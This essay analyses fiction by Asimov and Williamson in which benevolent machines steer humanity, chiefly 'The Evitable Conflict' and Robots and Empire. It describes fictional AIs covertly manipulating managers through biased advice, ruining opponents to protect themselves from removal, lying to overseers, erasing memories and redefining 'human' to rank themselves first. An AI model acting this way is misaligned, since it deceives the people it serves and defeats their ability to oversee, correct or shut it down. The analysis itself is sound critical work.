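# Benevolent machines in fiction that steer humanity by subtle means

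## Which stories are these, and what rules do their machines obey?

In several well-known works of science fiction, benevolent machines obey rules designed to protect people from them but end up directing human affairs anyway. The two classic examples are Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which four computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which small black robots arrive in a town and offer to do everybody's work.

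In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), Rama Vrasayana runs a plant that extracts iodine from brine. The Machine that plans the region's economy allows a rival with a more efficient process to set up in the same city, and never warns Vrasayana to renovate or merge. His plant goes into receivership, and he takes a job at the rival's plant with less pay and less responsibility. A regional official remarks that he is "not actually suffering".

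Four terms help describe such cases. A guardian machine is a fictional machine that protects or provides for people, means them well and is far more capable than they are, such as the computer that keeps Asimov's Asia fed on two thousand strains of yeast. Steering means bringing about the outcomes one has chosen for other people through their own decisions, without commanding or forcing them. Vrasayana, for example, kept his old equipment, lost to a better competitor and accepted a lesser job, though nobody ordered him out of his plant. A non-interference constraint is a rule that forbids a powerful machine to meddle in human affairs, either entirely or in specified ways, such as "never touch a person who has not agreed to it". The letter of a rule is what its words forbid, as opposed to what its writers wanted to prevent. For example, the letter of a law against striking people does not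 forbid a machine to bankrupt them.

### Asimov and the Three Laws

"The Evitable Conflict" appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950 and in *I, Robot* later that year. Asimov had been writing about robots for eleven years, largely out of impatience with what other people wrote about them. In *The Complete Robot*, a later collection, he sorts the robot stories he read in his teens into two classes, Robot-as-Menace and Robot-as-Pathos, and says he came to find the first kind unbearable. Its models were *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1921 play about artificial workers who wipe out humanity. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes him calling the standard plot, in which robots turn on their maker, a "dull hundred-times-told tale". Asimov granted that knowledge has its dangers but did not think people should retreat from it. His own robots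 were industrial products, designed by engineers for particular jobs and built with safety features, much as a circular saw is built with a guard.

The machines' safety features are the Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov worked them out with his editor, John W. Campbell, in 1940, and first listed them in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". Under the Second, it must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First Law. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the first two.

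In "Runaround", each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the strongest potential wins. Normally this produces the order First, Second, Third. But when an engineer on Mercury sends a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium, he gives the order so casually that the Second Law potential is weak. Speedy is also an expensive model, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law. Gas near the selenium pool can corrode Speedy's iron body. At a certain distance from the pool, the weak order and the strong aversion to danger cancel out, and Speedy runs in circles, babbling Gilbert and Sullivan. Only the First Law breaks the deadlock, when the engineer's partner walks out into lethal sunlight and Speedy has to rescue him.

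For the question of steering, the wording of Asimov's First Law matters more than the engineering. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A robot could obey the first part by doing nothing, but the second requires it to step in when it sees harm coming. Because the Second Law, which requires obedience, ranks below the First, the person being protected cannot order the robot to stop. So a rule that Asimov's engineers install to make robots safe also obliges those robots to act on their own judgement of what will hurt people.

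### Williamson and the Prime Directive

"With Folded Hands" appeared three years earlier, in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, also edited by Campbell. Its main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids and discovers that a competitor has opened in town. The new machines, called humanoids, wear yellow name plates stating their rule, which they call the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

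Most people now know the phrase "Prime Directive" from *Star Trek*, but Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) repeats the finding that Williamson's story was the first in science fiction to use it. His directive orders the machines to interfere, which is nearly the opposite of *Star Trek*'s rule forbidding Starfleet to interfere in the development of other societies.

The Prime Directive also does not rank serving, obeying and guarding, but in the story guarding takes precedence. When Underhill tells a humanoid that he would rather run his own business and look after himself, it replies that the Prime Directive makes this impossible. The directive's nine words do not forbid hurting people, though a humanoid assures Underhill that humanoids cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another".

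Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares Asimov's and Williamson's codes and finds the same basic points in both, except for self-preservation, which Williamson leaves out. That seems right, even though Asimov wrote a ranked list with explicit exceptions and Williamson wrote an advertising slogan. Under either code, a machine must protect people and may disregard their orders when it judges that protecting them requires it.

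The two writers had different reasons for writing about such machines. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he wrote his story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had begun to frighten American readers. It grew out of a feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run. He developed it from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand gravity, heat and radiation that he could not. That fragment gave Williamson his theme, that a perfect machine would be perfectly destructive. He noticed a more personal source only much later. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and scorpions, and his mother kept him in a crib for his safety long after he needed to be out of it. He said this had left him with a "distrust of benevolent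 protection".

It is less clear whether he also meant the story politically. When McCaffery suggested that the humanoids could stand for any protective arrangement that becomes constricting, from a seat belt to a government, Williamson answered "Exactly". But in a comment under Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson’s With Folded Hands*, a retired army major, Richard Centner, remembers telling Williamson that the story portrayed a well-meaning tyranny. He recalls that Williamson seemed shocked and said it was about misused technology. Centner was recalling an old conversation, and Williamson may simply have resisted the reading because it came from a political opponent.

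Asimov was also concerned about the bomb. In "The Evitable Conflict" the world's chief executive, Stephen Byerley, recounts centuries of wars that people had thought inevitable: dynastic wars, religious wars, wars over colonies, and finally wars of ideology in which the combatants had atomic weapons. The robots arrive just in time to end the cycle, which is what the title refers to. Williamson's humanoids are the same kind of invention as the bomb, whereas Asimov's Machines save people from it.

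### The contrast with open rule

Many fictional computers take over without subtlety. The best known may be Colossus, in the 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones. According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, the United States of North America builds it to respond automatically to nuclear attack. Hachette Australia's *Colossus* describes how it then uses its control of nuclear weapons to subjugate humankind. In the film version, it ignores all commands, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*.

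Colossus differs from the guardian machines more reliably in method than in motive. In EBSCO's summary of the trilogy, it remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves. But it controls people by threatening them, and this method determines how much a reader can learn about rules from the story. Colossus would breach Asimov's First and Second Laws almost as soon as somebody switched it on. A ban on threatening people would cover all of its conduct if it held, so the novel mostly raises the question of how to make a machine keep a rule at all.

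A quiet machine obeys its rule, so if the people who wrote the rule would have hated the result, the fault must lie in the rule itself. Quiet control is also hard to notice. People under Colossus know what governs them and can at least conspire against it, but Byerley tours the planet, interviews the heads of all four economic regions, and still comes home suspecting the wrong party.

Williamson's humanoids are a less clear example of subtle steering than Asimov's Machines. They expand through free trials and signed forms, but Troynovant notes that they also operate on the brains of people who find their protection frustrating, to remove the urge to rebel.

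### Later stories

Both authors returned to their machines, and others took up the idea. Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* (1949) is set ninety years later and, according to Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoid Touch by Jack Williamson*, follows an engineer and a few people with psychic powers in another failed attempt to stop the robots. Perhaps fifty newspapers reviewed it, and Williamson told McCaffery that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. He tried to work out an alternative in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980). In Asimov's "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a company's two robots must work out which human beings a robot should obey, a task their makers set them. In his *Robots and Empire* (1985), two other robots add the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the First and puts preventing harm to humanity above preventing harm to any one person. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which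 began in 1987, describe a rich and easygoing civilisation in the care of enormously intelligent Minds, whose agents meddle in less fortunate societies. The 2004 film *I, Robot* gives the reasoning of Asimov's Machines to a computer, VIKI, that enforces it with robot troops, so the story is again about open rule rather than steering.

### What a story can test

Clarke reads Asimov's robot stories as thought experiments, in which the author specifies a design and then works out what would follow from it. A March 2026 Deseret News article on "The Evitable Conflict" uses the word "laboratory" for the same practice. The comparison is useful if we are strict about what kind of result the stories produce.

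A story can show that a machine's rule does not exclude an outcome nobody wants. It only has to describe, without contradiction, a machine that obeys the rule throughout while the outcome happens anyway. One such story is enough, even though its events are invented, just as one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

The test fails if the events turn out to be impossible or if the machine broke the rule at some point. Vrasayana's case may fail for the second reason. If losing his plant and part of his salary counts as harm, the Machine violated the First Law, and his story shows only what happens when a machine violates it. Anyone who uses the case against the First Law therefore needs to explain what "harm" means.

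A story cannot show how probable its outcome is. Even if R permits O, O might follow once in a million trials or nearly every time, and authors do not choose plots by how often the events would happen. In McCaffery's interview, Williamson admits that a writer may choose "the least probable event rather than the most probable", because the story needs surprise. Clarke reports that Asimov was grateful the Laws were ambiguous enough to keep him in plots. The machines' good intentions are also the author's decision, so they are not evidence that a real machine would have them.

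Within those limits, the method can seriously weaken an argument, and Asimov provides one to apply it to. In "Evidence", the robot psychologist Susan Calvin maintains that a robot would make the best possible head of government. She says the Laws would leave it "incapable of tyranny", and that it would step down after a decent term. In "The Evitable Conflict", the next story in the book, four machines are under the same Laws. They hold no office and do nobody more than slight harm, but by the last page Calvin tells Byerley that "no one can stop them".

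## How do Asimov's Machines direct the world economy without breaking the First Law?

The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" give advice that nobody has to take. At the end of the story, Susan Calvin argues that they still get the results they want because they know how far each manager will depart from their advice and adjust it to compensate. She thinks they also ease opponents out of important jobs by letting those opponents' projects fail. In her view, the First Law allows slight harm to some people if it protects a larger number. She admits she is guessing, and nobody in the story can confirm her explanation.

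Most of the story is one conversation. In 2052 Stephen Byerley, who is completing his second term as World Co-ordinator, invites Calvin to his study in New York. Small mistakes have begun to appear in the economy, and he fears they may be the first step towards another war.

### How the Machines work

Asimov divides the world into four regions: Eastern (1.7 billion people), Northern (800 million), Tropic (500 million) and European (300 million). Each has a Machine, which plans its production, and a human Vice-Co-ordinator, who has little left to do. In Shanghai, the Eastern capital, Vice-Co-ordinator Ching Hso-lin tells Byerley that his post is largely "a sinecure". His region lives mostly on yeast, and its Machine has to predict which flavours will go out of fashion and what nutrients each new strain will need.

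Nobody understands the Machines in detail. Vincent Silver, the director of research at U. S. Robots, told Byerley that a team of mathematicians had worked for several years on a positronic brain that could do certain calculations. They used that brain to design a more complicated one, then used the new brain to design another, and so on through ten steps. When Byerley asked Silver to have his staff check the Machines for faults, Silver replied that no human being could.

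The Machines also cannot make anyone obey. Byerley says that people follow the Machines' directions because they know this is the wisest course. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, says of his Machine, "We do what it says," but then calls it "just a convenience" that his people could manage without.

### What goes wrong

The mistakes that worry Byerley are small. World Steel has overproduced by twenty thousand long tons, no more than the world uses in a few days. The Mexican Canal is two months late. The mercury mines at Almadén in Spain have produced too little since the previous spring. A yeast works at Tientsin has shut down several vats and laid off a few thousand workers, some of whom have gone to a new plant in Ceylon. On a tour of the regions, Byerley also hears about Rama Vrasayana, an iodine producer who lost his plant to a more efficient rival.

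The only figures for overall waste come from Byerley's conversation with Ching and cover only the Eastern Region. Ching says that defective supply and demand cost the region less than a tenth of one percent of its turnover in the past year. Byerley replies that the figure was nearer a thousandth of one percent in the Machine's first years. On a million dollars of turnover, the loss has risen from about ten dollars to nearly a thousand.

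Ching is not alarmed. He says the region's yeast industry has grown twentyfold and that imperfections increase with complications. Complexity may explain part of the rise, but both figures are shares of turnover, so they already allow for growth in size. For complexity to explain the whole rise, the region would have to be almost a hundred times harder to plan than before.

### How Byerley and Calvin narrow down the causes

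Byerley first suspects the Machines. Silver tells him that they correct their own errors and that a fault in their circuits would violate the laws of nature. Byerley accepts this, although Silver has also told him that nobody can inspect the circuits.

That leads Byerley to suspect the data. Calvin points out that a single bad input could explain the imperfect results from all four Machines, because each relies on the results of the other three. Hiram Mackenzie, the Northern Vice-Co-ordinator and the only one of the four with training in robotics, thinks a bad input is very unlikely. People and mechanical devices both screen the data, and the Machine rejects anything that conflicts with what it already knows. If somebody told it that the average July temperature in Iowa was 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would not give an answer. To deceive it, a saboteur would need a set of false data that was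 consistent throughout and wrong only in ways the Machine could not detect, which Mackenzie considers practically impossible.

Byerley concludes that the Machines are giving the right answers and that managers are ignoring them. He blames the Society for Humanity, a mainly Northern association of factory heads and company directors who hate being "the Machine's office-boy". Its members include five directors of World Steel, the canal engineer Francisco Villafranca, Vrasayana, and at least one of the men involved in Consolidated Cinnabar, the Northern company that ran the Almadén mines. Byerley thinks they are disrupting the economy to destroy public faith in the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post, and make applicants for executive and technical jobs swear they are not members. He concedes that people will lose some civil liberties.

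Calvin remarks that the men Byerley has named have all done badly. He answers that people who disobey good advice get worse results, and that the saboteurs have accepted this. Her main objection is that such sabotage could not work, because the Machines learn to expect disobedience and correct for it.

Calvin argues that if the Machines are sound, their data are good and disobedience makes no difference, then the Machines must have intended these results. They work for everybody rather than for any single person, so the First Law has become a rule against harming humanity, an early form of the Zeroth Law. Destroying the Machines would harm humanity by disrupting the economy more than anything else could, so they have to protect themselves from people who want to get rid of them. Byerley thinks that the Society's members caused the failures, but Calvin thinks that the Machines caused them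 in order to remove the members.

Calvin and Byerley reach her explanation by eliminating the alternatives, so it could be wrong if they rejected one for a bad reason or overlooked another. Deseret News, however, retells the story with her explanation as the solution to the mystery.

### Correcting for disobedience

The claim that disobedience makes no difference is the easiest to test, because it is partly arithmetic. Calvin says that whenever a manager disobeys the Machine, his action becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine learns how much he disobeys and in which direction, and biases its next instruction so that his disobedience produces the right result.

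If a steel manager always makes 80% of what the Machine tells him to make, the Machine would ask him for 125 units to get 100. In general, it divides the amount it wants by the fraction a manager usually delivers, so it would ask for about 91 units from one who always overshoots by a tenth. Both managers would make the amount the Machine wants, even though they may believe they are defying it.

The same correction works for a manager with his own opinion about the right amount. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a person who settles on a weighted average of her own prior opinion and an adviser's recommendation. An adviser who knows the opinion and the weights can cancel the opinion's effect. If the steel manager gives the Machine's advice a weight of 80% and his own opinion 20%, and he would have made nothing by himself, the formula again gives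 125. If he would have made 60, the Machine needs to ask for only 110, since 80% of 110 is 88 and 20% of 60 is 12, which add up to 100.

Real people often follow advice part of the way. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products. They then showed each participant one of two AI-generated portfolios, one riskier than the other, and let them revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final choices. Of the 81% who changed anything, nearly all moved towards the recommendation, and they went about halfway. An adviser who wanted to move such people by ten points might therefore suggest twenty. This could easily fail. Each participant saw only one recommendation, so the experiment does not show whether people would still go halfway if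 the adviser exaggerated.

The correction cannot work on people like the other 19%, who changed nothing. If a manager ignores the Machine completely, he will make the same amount whether it asks for 125 units or 125,000. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, include this case in their model of advice, where a person with zero adherence carries on as before. They also cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time.

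Erratic managers cause a different problem. In the model by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, a person may follow the advice on some occasions and her usual practice on others. A manager might obey fully on four days out of five, at random, and shut the mill on the other. If the Machine asks for 125 units a day, it will get 100 on average, but either 125 or nothing on any one day. That may be good enough for steel, which can be stored, but not for a canal, where an engineer who digs at the right angle only on average can still cause a collapse that buries people.

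A second adviser can make a manager just as unpredictable. Suppose the steel manager, who would make nothing if left alone, has a friend in the Society for Humanity who always tells him to make nothing. He phones this friend half the time, and the friend's advice then gets half the total weight. Under Liu and Sinchaisri's formula, the Machine should ask for 150 units to minimize its average squared error. It will then get 120 units when he doesn't phone and 60 when he does, instead of the 100 it wants. If the Machine knew in advance whether he would phone, it could get exactly 100 each time.

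Calvin assumes the Machine knows such things, since she says it judges disobedience "exactly". Engineers who design advice for drivers or people setting thermostats assume less. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) models a person's response as a probability distribution that depends on the advice and the circumstances. A designer with that distribution knows how likely each response is, but not which one will come next.

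The correction also works only if the manager doesn't know about it. If he discovers that the Machine has been adding a quarter to his orders and still wants to make only 80 units, he will deliver 64% of the 125. Once the Machine learns this, it will ask for about 156, and he can respond by delivering an even smaller share. Liu and Sinchaisri rule this out by assuming that the person does not try to decode the adviser's strategy. The Machines need the same to be true of their managers, which gives them a practical reason for secrecy that Calvin never mentions.

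She therefore goes too far when she says that the Machine "cannot be disobeyed". The Machine has to detect a habit of disobedience before it can correct for it, so managers who all stopped cooperating at once could cause shortages for a while. Her argument does hold for a long campaign by people with regular habits. The trouble at Almadén has lasted for months, which should have been long enough for the Machine to adjust. But Madame Szegeczowska, the European Vice-Co-ordinator, suspects that Consolidated Cinnabar's board never consulted the Machine. If so, the Machine could not have corrected the company's output by changing its advice to the board.

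### Reaching people who do not listen

The Machine could still affect Consolidated Cinnabar through its advice to the company's suppliers, customers and competitors. If they follow that advice, a manager who ignores the Machine can end up with a failing business.

Vrasayana lost his plant this way. According to Ching, one of the Machine's chief functions is to keep factories from crowding into one area and competing harmfully, yet it let the rival plant open and did not warn Vrasayana. Neither decision looked like an attack. The rival plant's process was spreading anyway, and Ching was surprised by the lack of warning but did not think it worth pursuing.

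Villafranca's downfall came after part of the canal caved in and officials ran his data through the Machine again. The new answers differed from the ones he had used, which had not allowed for the effect of heavy rain on the shape of the cut. Villafranca protested that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. Ngoma did not believe him, telling Byerley that the man "wasn't going to blame himself", but if Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth.

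At Almadén, poor results were enough to bring about a change of owners. The recent economic troubles had made people in Spain restive, and Consolidated Cinnabar is selling the mines to a group of Spaniards. Szegeczowska expects the new owners to follow the Machine more closely.

| Target | What went wrong | What the target lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rama Vrasayana, iodine producer | A more efficient rival opened in his city, and the Machine did not warn him | His plant; he now works for the rival, with less pay and responsibility |
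| Francisco Villafranca, canal engineer | Part of the canal caved in, and the Machine's new answers contradicted the ones he had used | His position; he refused a subordinate job and quit |
| Consolidated Cinnabar | Mercury production at Almadén fell | Control of the mines |
| The Society's members on the board of World Steel | The company made too much steel | Their grip on the industry, which Calvin says they are losing "or will" |

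The workers laid off at Tientsin do not fit this pattern. Byerley never connects them with the Society, and Calvin leaves them out of her explanation. The Machine may have disrupted the lives of a few thousand bystanders for reasons that nobody in the story discovers. Or the layoffs may have been ordinary adjustments to changing tastes in yeast, in which case not every irregularity on Byerley's list was part of a campaign by the Machines.

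Byerley's proposed ban would also take important jobs away from the Society's members. Calvin predicts that he will be "hampered at every turn" if he tries it. She does not explain why the Machines would resist a man trying to protect them. One possible reason is that his law would publicly punish every member, including those who threaten nobody. The Machines have removed only a few people, and of those only Villafranca is known to have blamed a Machine.

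### The limit on harm

None of these people has suffered much, and Calvin thinks the First Law guarantees this. She tells Byerley that a Machine cannot harm anyone "more than minimally", and then only "to save a greater number".

The First Law contains no such exception. It forbids a robot to injure a human being, however many others might benefit. Asimov's later robots do compare numbers. In "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him", a researcher explains that a robot forced to harm either one person or five will harm the one. But that robot has no harmless option, whereas Vrasayana's Machine could have warned him. It can justify its silence only by counting the harm that people might suffer if the Society eventually destroyed the Machines, which could include a world war. If a Machine may count a possible war, the condition about a greater number hardly restricts it, because almost anything it did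 to one person would be less bad than a war.

The other condition, that the harm must be minimal, is ambiguous. It might set a fixed limit, so that a Machine could make people lose their jobs but never do anything worse. Or it might allow the least harm that will remove the threat, in which case stubborn opponents would suffer more. Vrasayana took a job at the rival plant and apparently gave no more trouble, but if he had used that job to organise against the Machines, they might have had to take it from him too. The story does not show which limit the Machines obey, because mild penalties never fail in the cases it describes.

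The canal is hard to reconcile with either interpretation. If the Machine deliberately gave Villafranca a false answer, it caused a cave-in on a construction site. Ngoma recalls that nobody died, but to stay within Calvin's limit, the Machine would have needed to be confident beforehand that nobody would.

### The refusal to explain

In strict secrecy, Byerley and Silver had already given a Machine the original data for the steel decision, its answer, and the record of what had happened since, and asked it to explain the discrepancy. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

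Silver thought the Machine might have lacked data, though he considered this unlikely. Or the First Law might have prevented it from admitting that it could answer a question whose data implied that it could harm a human being. Calvin's interpretation is close to this second one, but in hers the Machine is deliberately keeping a secret. She points out that it refused to admit any explanation without denying that it had one. She reasons that people might be unhappy and their pride might suffer if they learned that the Machines were directing their future, and the Machines must not make people unhappy.

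She adds that people might resist if they knew where the Machines were taking them. People can't tell whether the best society for human beings would be pastoral, completely urban, divided into rigid castes, or without government. The Machines may know, and may be moving the world toward that society without saying so.

If Calvin's reading is right, the Machine's reply was false in its ordinary sense, because saying that a matter admits of no explanation normally means that no explanation exists. This is not a serious objection, since the Three Laws do not forbid robots to lie. The Second Law gives her reading some support. It requires a robot to do what people ask unless this would conflict with the First Law, so if the Machine knew the answer and withheld it, it must have judged that the answer would harm somebody. But that harm need not have been to humanity's pride. The Machine could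 have been protecting the directors of World Steel from embarrassment.

Calvin's own behaviour is also hard to reconcile with her explanation. If the explanation harms the people who learn it, she should not be telling Byerley. Five years later she tells the whole story to a reporter from the Interplanetary Press, who has already told her he has a potential audience of three billion. The Machines do not stop her. Perhaps they don't need to, as long as people can only guess whether she is right.

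### Other explanations, and whether anyone could check

Byerley and Calvin rule out false data, but they never properly consider that a Machine could also make mistakes because relevant data was missing. Mackenzie suggests this when Byerley asks him to account for the errors. He says it is a great mistake to think that the Machine knows everything, and gives the example of cotton buyers, who cannot put their own skill into numbers. Ngoma remembers a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because there were too few women nearby and nobody had thought to feed the Machine "sexual data".

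Missing data would not explain why so many of the losses fell on members of the Society. This is the best evidence for Calvin's theory, although Byerley gives too little information to show how strong it is. He says the Society is small but its members are powerful. If one director in ten belonged to it, a board of twelve would have about a 72% chance of including at least one member. On that assumption, finding a member at Consolidated Cinnabar means very little, though finding five at World Steel is much harder to dismiss as chance. But Byerley does not say how many members run companies that are doing well, and he started with whichever problems happened "to come to mind". He also does not say when Vrasayana joined, so Vrasayana may have turned against the Machines because he lost his plant.

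The canal might have an innocent explanation that follows from Calvin's account of how the Machines allow for disobedience. If Villafranca usually did less than the Machine told him to, it would have exaggerated its instructions. If he then followed one faithfully, as he said he did, he would have gone too far. When officials ran the problem again without allowing for his habits, the Machine would have given a different answer. In that case the Machine failed to predict that he would obey, and had no plan to ruin him.

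Someone could have checked at least part of his story with a copy of the Machine's original answer, which would have shown whether the answer later changed. Nobody mentions looking for a copy, and Ngoma cannot find his own papers on the affair. But even a complete record of the Machine's advice would not reveal its intentions. If it adjusts its advice to each person, a request for 125 units might mean that it wants 125, that it wants 100 from a manager who delivers 80%, or that it wants the manager to produce too much and lose his job. Its own designers cannot work out from its circuits which result it is aiming at.

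Calvin expects the directors of World Steel to lose control of their industry and Byerley's ban to run into trouble. Even if she is right, that would not settle the matter either, because both could happen without the Machines. Directors who make too much steel may lose influence anyway, and loyalty oaths tend to provoke opposition.

Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing. She agrees, but says her guess rests on "a lifetime's experience with robots". Earlier in the evening she was less confident, telling him that the Machines were too specialised to have a personality, which left little room for the Laws to interact and made her usual method "virtually useless".

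Asimov supported part of Calvin's theory in "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him", which takes place about a century later. The majority stockholder of U. S. Robots reflects that the Machines had "steered mankind" for a generation, though he doesn't mention the Society for Humanity or any harm to its members. The story also contradicts Calvin's claim that the Machines would be inevitable "from now on". After solving the ecological problems that threatened society, the Machines phased themselves out. They had concluded that people would come to depend on them, that this would be harmful, and that the First Law therefore required them to stop.

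## What happens when a machine decides what counts as harm, and who counts as human?

Susan Calvin's theory about the Machines depends on a change to the wording of the First Law. Because the Machines work for everybody, she says, their version replaces "a human being" with "humanity". She treats this as an obvious consequence of their job, but it means the law protects humanity as a whole rather than each person.

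Asimov's original wording forbids an action if it harms even one person. Calvin's wording forbids it only if the total harm to everyone is greater than some other action would cause. A man whom the Machine was ruining could show that it had broken the original rule just by showing that he was being harmed. Under Calvin's rule, his loss would be only one part of a total covering 3.3 billion people.

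A machine that adds up harm can also count harm that may never happen. If a war would kill all 3.3 billion people, and killing one man made that war less likely by one chance in a billion, his death would save 3.3 lives on average. Nobody can estimate the probability of a war to nine decimal places, so the man's safety would depend on a number the machine had more or less made up. Calvin says the Machines may do only minimal harm, but her wording of the law doesn't include that limit.

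The original law does have a gap, because some emergencies require a robot to compare harms. Clarke points out that the law doesn't cover a single terrorist who threatens many lives, since a robot would break it whether it hurt him or stood by. A character in Asimov's "The Tercentenary Incident" (1976) asks what a robot should do if harming one person would save two others, "or even three billion others". A robot in such an emergency has to weigh the number of lives at stake, unlike the Machine that let Vrasayana's plant fail.

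### The Zeroth Law

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots, R. Daneel Olivaw and R. Giskard Reventlov, work out the same law for themselves. Daneel looks human, while Giskard looks like a machine and can secretly read and adjust minds.

Daneel and Giskard take their first step towards it on the planet Solaria. Fandom's *Robots and Empire* recounts that an overseer robot there attacks visitors because its makers have defined "human" to include only people who speak with a Solarian accent. Daneel and Giskard conclude that the Laws may be "whatever those who design robots define them to be", and they settle on a broad definition of "human" that covers the whole species *Homo sapiens*. One of them then starts to suggest that if people can modify the Laws, perhaps robots can too, but the idea is so dangerous to a robot's brain that he cannot finish his sentence.

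The second step comes from Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth and Daneel's former partner. On his deathbed, Baley told Daneel that one life is only a thread in a tapestry, and that he should keep his mind on the tapestry. Baley was trying to spare the robot the damage of watching a friend die. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* traces the Zeroth Law to this speech, which leads Daneel to conclude that humanity matters more than any one human being.

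The roboticist Vasilia Aliena objects at once that she can point to an injured person, but nobody can point to humanity or see an injury to it. The robots eventually answer that Giskard can sense the "hum" of all the minds on Earth, so one can point to humanity after all. Clarke suspects that robots who learn to reason about abstractions will also become good at sophistry, and this answer supports his suspicion. The hum might show that humanity exists, but Giskard would still need to know whether a particular change in it was an injury.

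Vasilia has also discovered that Giskard can read minds, and he makes her forget it. Clarke explains that the Laws permit this because people would be alarmed to learn of such a robot, and alarm is a kind of harm, so the robot may protect them by removing the knowledge. By the same reasoning, Giskard may alter the mind of anyone who learns enough to object to him.

Giskard had been influencing people long before he had a law to justify it. According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, he used his powers to encourage emigration from Earth and reprogrammed some of Earth's robots to make officials more supportive of it.

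The Zeroth Law allows Giskard to go much further. Kelden Amadiro, a politician from the planet Aurora, and his assistant Levular Mandamus have built a device that will make Earth's crust more radioactive. Amadiro wants it to work quickly, which would kill the people living there, while Mandamus wants a slow increase that would give them time to leave. Giskard stops Amadiro and wipes his memory of the plan, but he lets Mandamus set the device to work over 150 years. Giskard believes that people's attachment to Earth is holding them back, and that losing it will make them settle the galaxy.

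Giskard does not switch the device on himself, but this would not excuse him under the First Law, which also forbids a robot to let people come to harm. To justify his inaction he needs the Zeroth Law, and the justification depends on what "humanity" means. Clarke says it can mean all individual human beings, or something separate from them, as "the State" is separate from its citizens. If Giskard counts individuals, he has to weigh billions of people losing their planet against benefits that will go mostly to people not yet born. If humanity is something separate, it gains a galaxy, and he does not have to weigh those individual losses. The Zeroth Law does not specify which meaning a robot should use.

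Giskard's decision destroys him because, according to Wikipedia's *R. Daneel Olivaw*, he has harmed people in violation of the First Law and cannot tell whether humanity will benefit in the long run. Before he shuts down, he passes his mental powers to Daneel.

The First Law thus still has some force, but it acts too late to help Earth, because the device keeps running after Giskard stops functioning. His powers pass to Daneel, who adapts to the new law gradually and survives. The story gives little reason to hope that a robot's doubts will restrain it, since the robot less troubled by the new law is left in charge.

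### Twenty thousand years later

In *Foundation and Earth* (Asimov, 1986), Golan Trevize, a traveller searching for Earth, finds Daneel, now about twenty thousand years old, living inside the Moon. Daneel tells him that the Zeroth Law solved the robots' problems in theory, but in practice they could never decide what it required. They could judge an injury to a person, but humanity was still an abstraction, as Vasilia had said.

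Daneel could not find a definition that fitted humanity, so he set out to change humanity into something less abstract. He founded Gaia, a planet on which every person, animal and rock shares in one mind, as a model for a galaxy that would do the same. A single organism can be hurt or healthy, so a robot could tell whether it was obeying the law. Daneel also gave the Gaians' minds an equivalent of the Laws of Robotics so that they would value the whole above themselves.

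When progress on Gaia seemed hopeless, he also helped to develop psychohistory, a mathematical science that predicts the behaviour of very large populations. Its founder used it to set up the First and Second Foundations, two organisations meant to shape the galaxy's future.

The Laws prevented Daneel from imposing Gaia on the galaxy himself, because doing so might harm humanity. A human had to make the decision, and it fell to Trevize, who has a gift for reaching correct conclusions from too little information. In the previous novel, he chose between a galaxy led by the First Foundation, one led by the Second, and one modelled on Gaia. As far as he knew, he chose freely, but all three options had grown out of Daneel's projects.

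### Robots that count themselves as human

A machine that weighs harm to humanity still has to give each person some weight. If it can decide who is human, it can exclude people or give them less weight. In "Feminine Intuition" (1969), Calvin says that the First Law protects any human being, so to a robot "all men are truly equal". Five years later, in "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him", her successors at U. S. Robots give up that principle to sell more robots.

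The company wants to bring robots to Earth, where children, criminals and fools could give them orders. Its director of research, Keith Harriman, therefore builds a series of robots that can decide whom to obey by judging qualities such as intelligence, maturity and social responsibility. He expects this to affect mainly the Second Law, and says that even the most valuable robot must still destroy itself for "the most useless human being".

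Two of these robots, George Nine and George Ten, reason their way out of that arrangement in a whispered conversation that lasts a month. George Nine says he must define "human being" to apply the Second Law, and that appearance is no help because people who look alike may differ in intelligence or character. He concludes that the law requires him to obey whoever is most fit "by mind, character, and knowledge". George Ten then asks him which of all the reasoning individuals he has met is the fittest, disregarding shape and form, and George Nine names George Ten.

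George Ten objects that he is a robot and that George Nine's brain contains a criterion for telling metal from flesh, but the instruction to disregard shape and form overrides that criterion. The two robots conclude that they count as human beings under the Three Laws and take priority over humans made of flesh. Harriman had wanted to change how robots respond to orders, but the First Law also uses the words "human being", so the robots now put their own protection first too.

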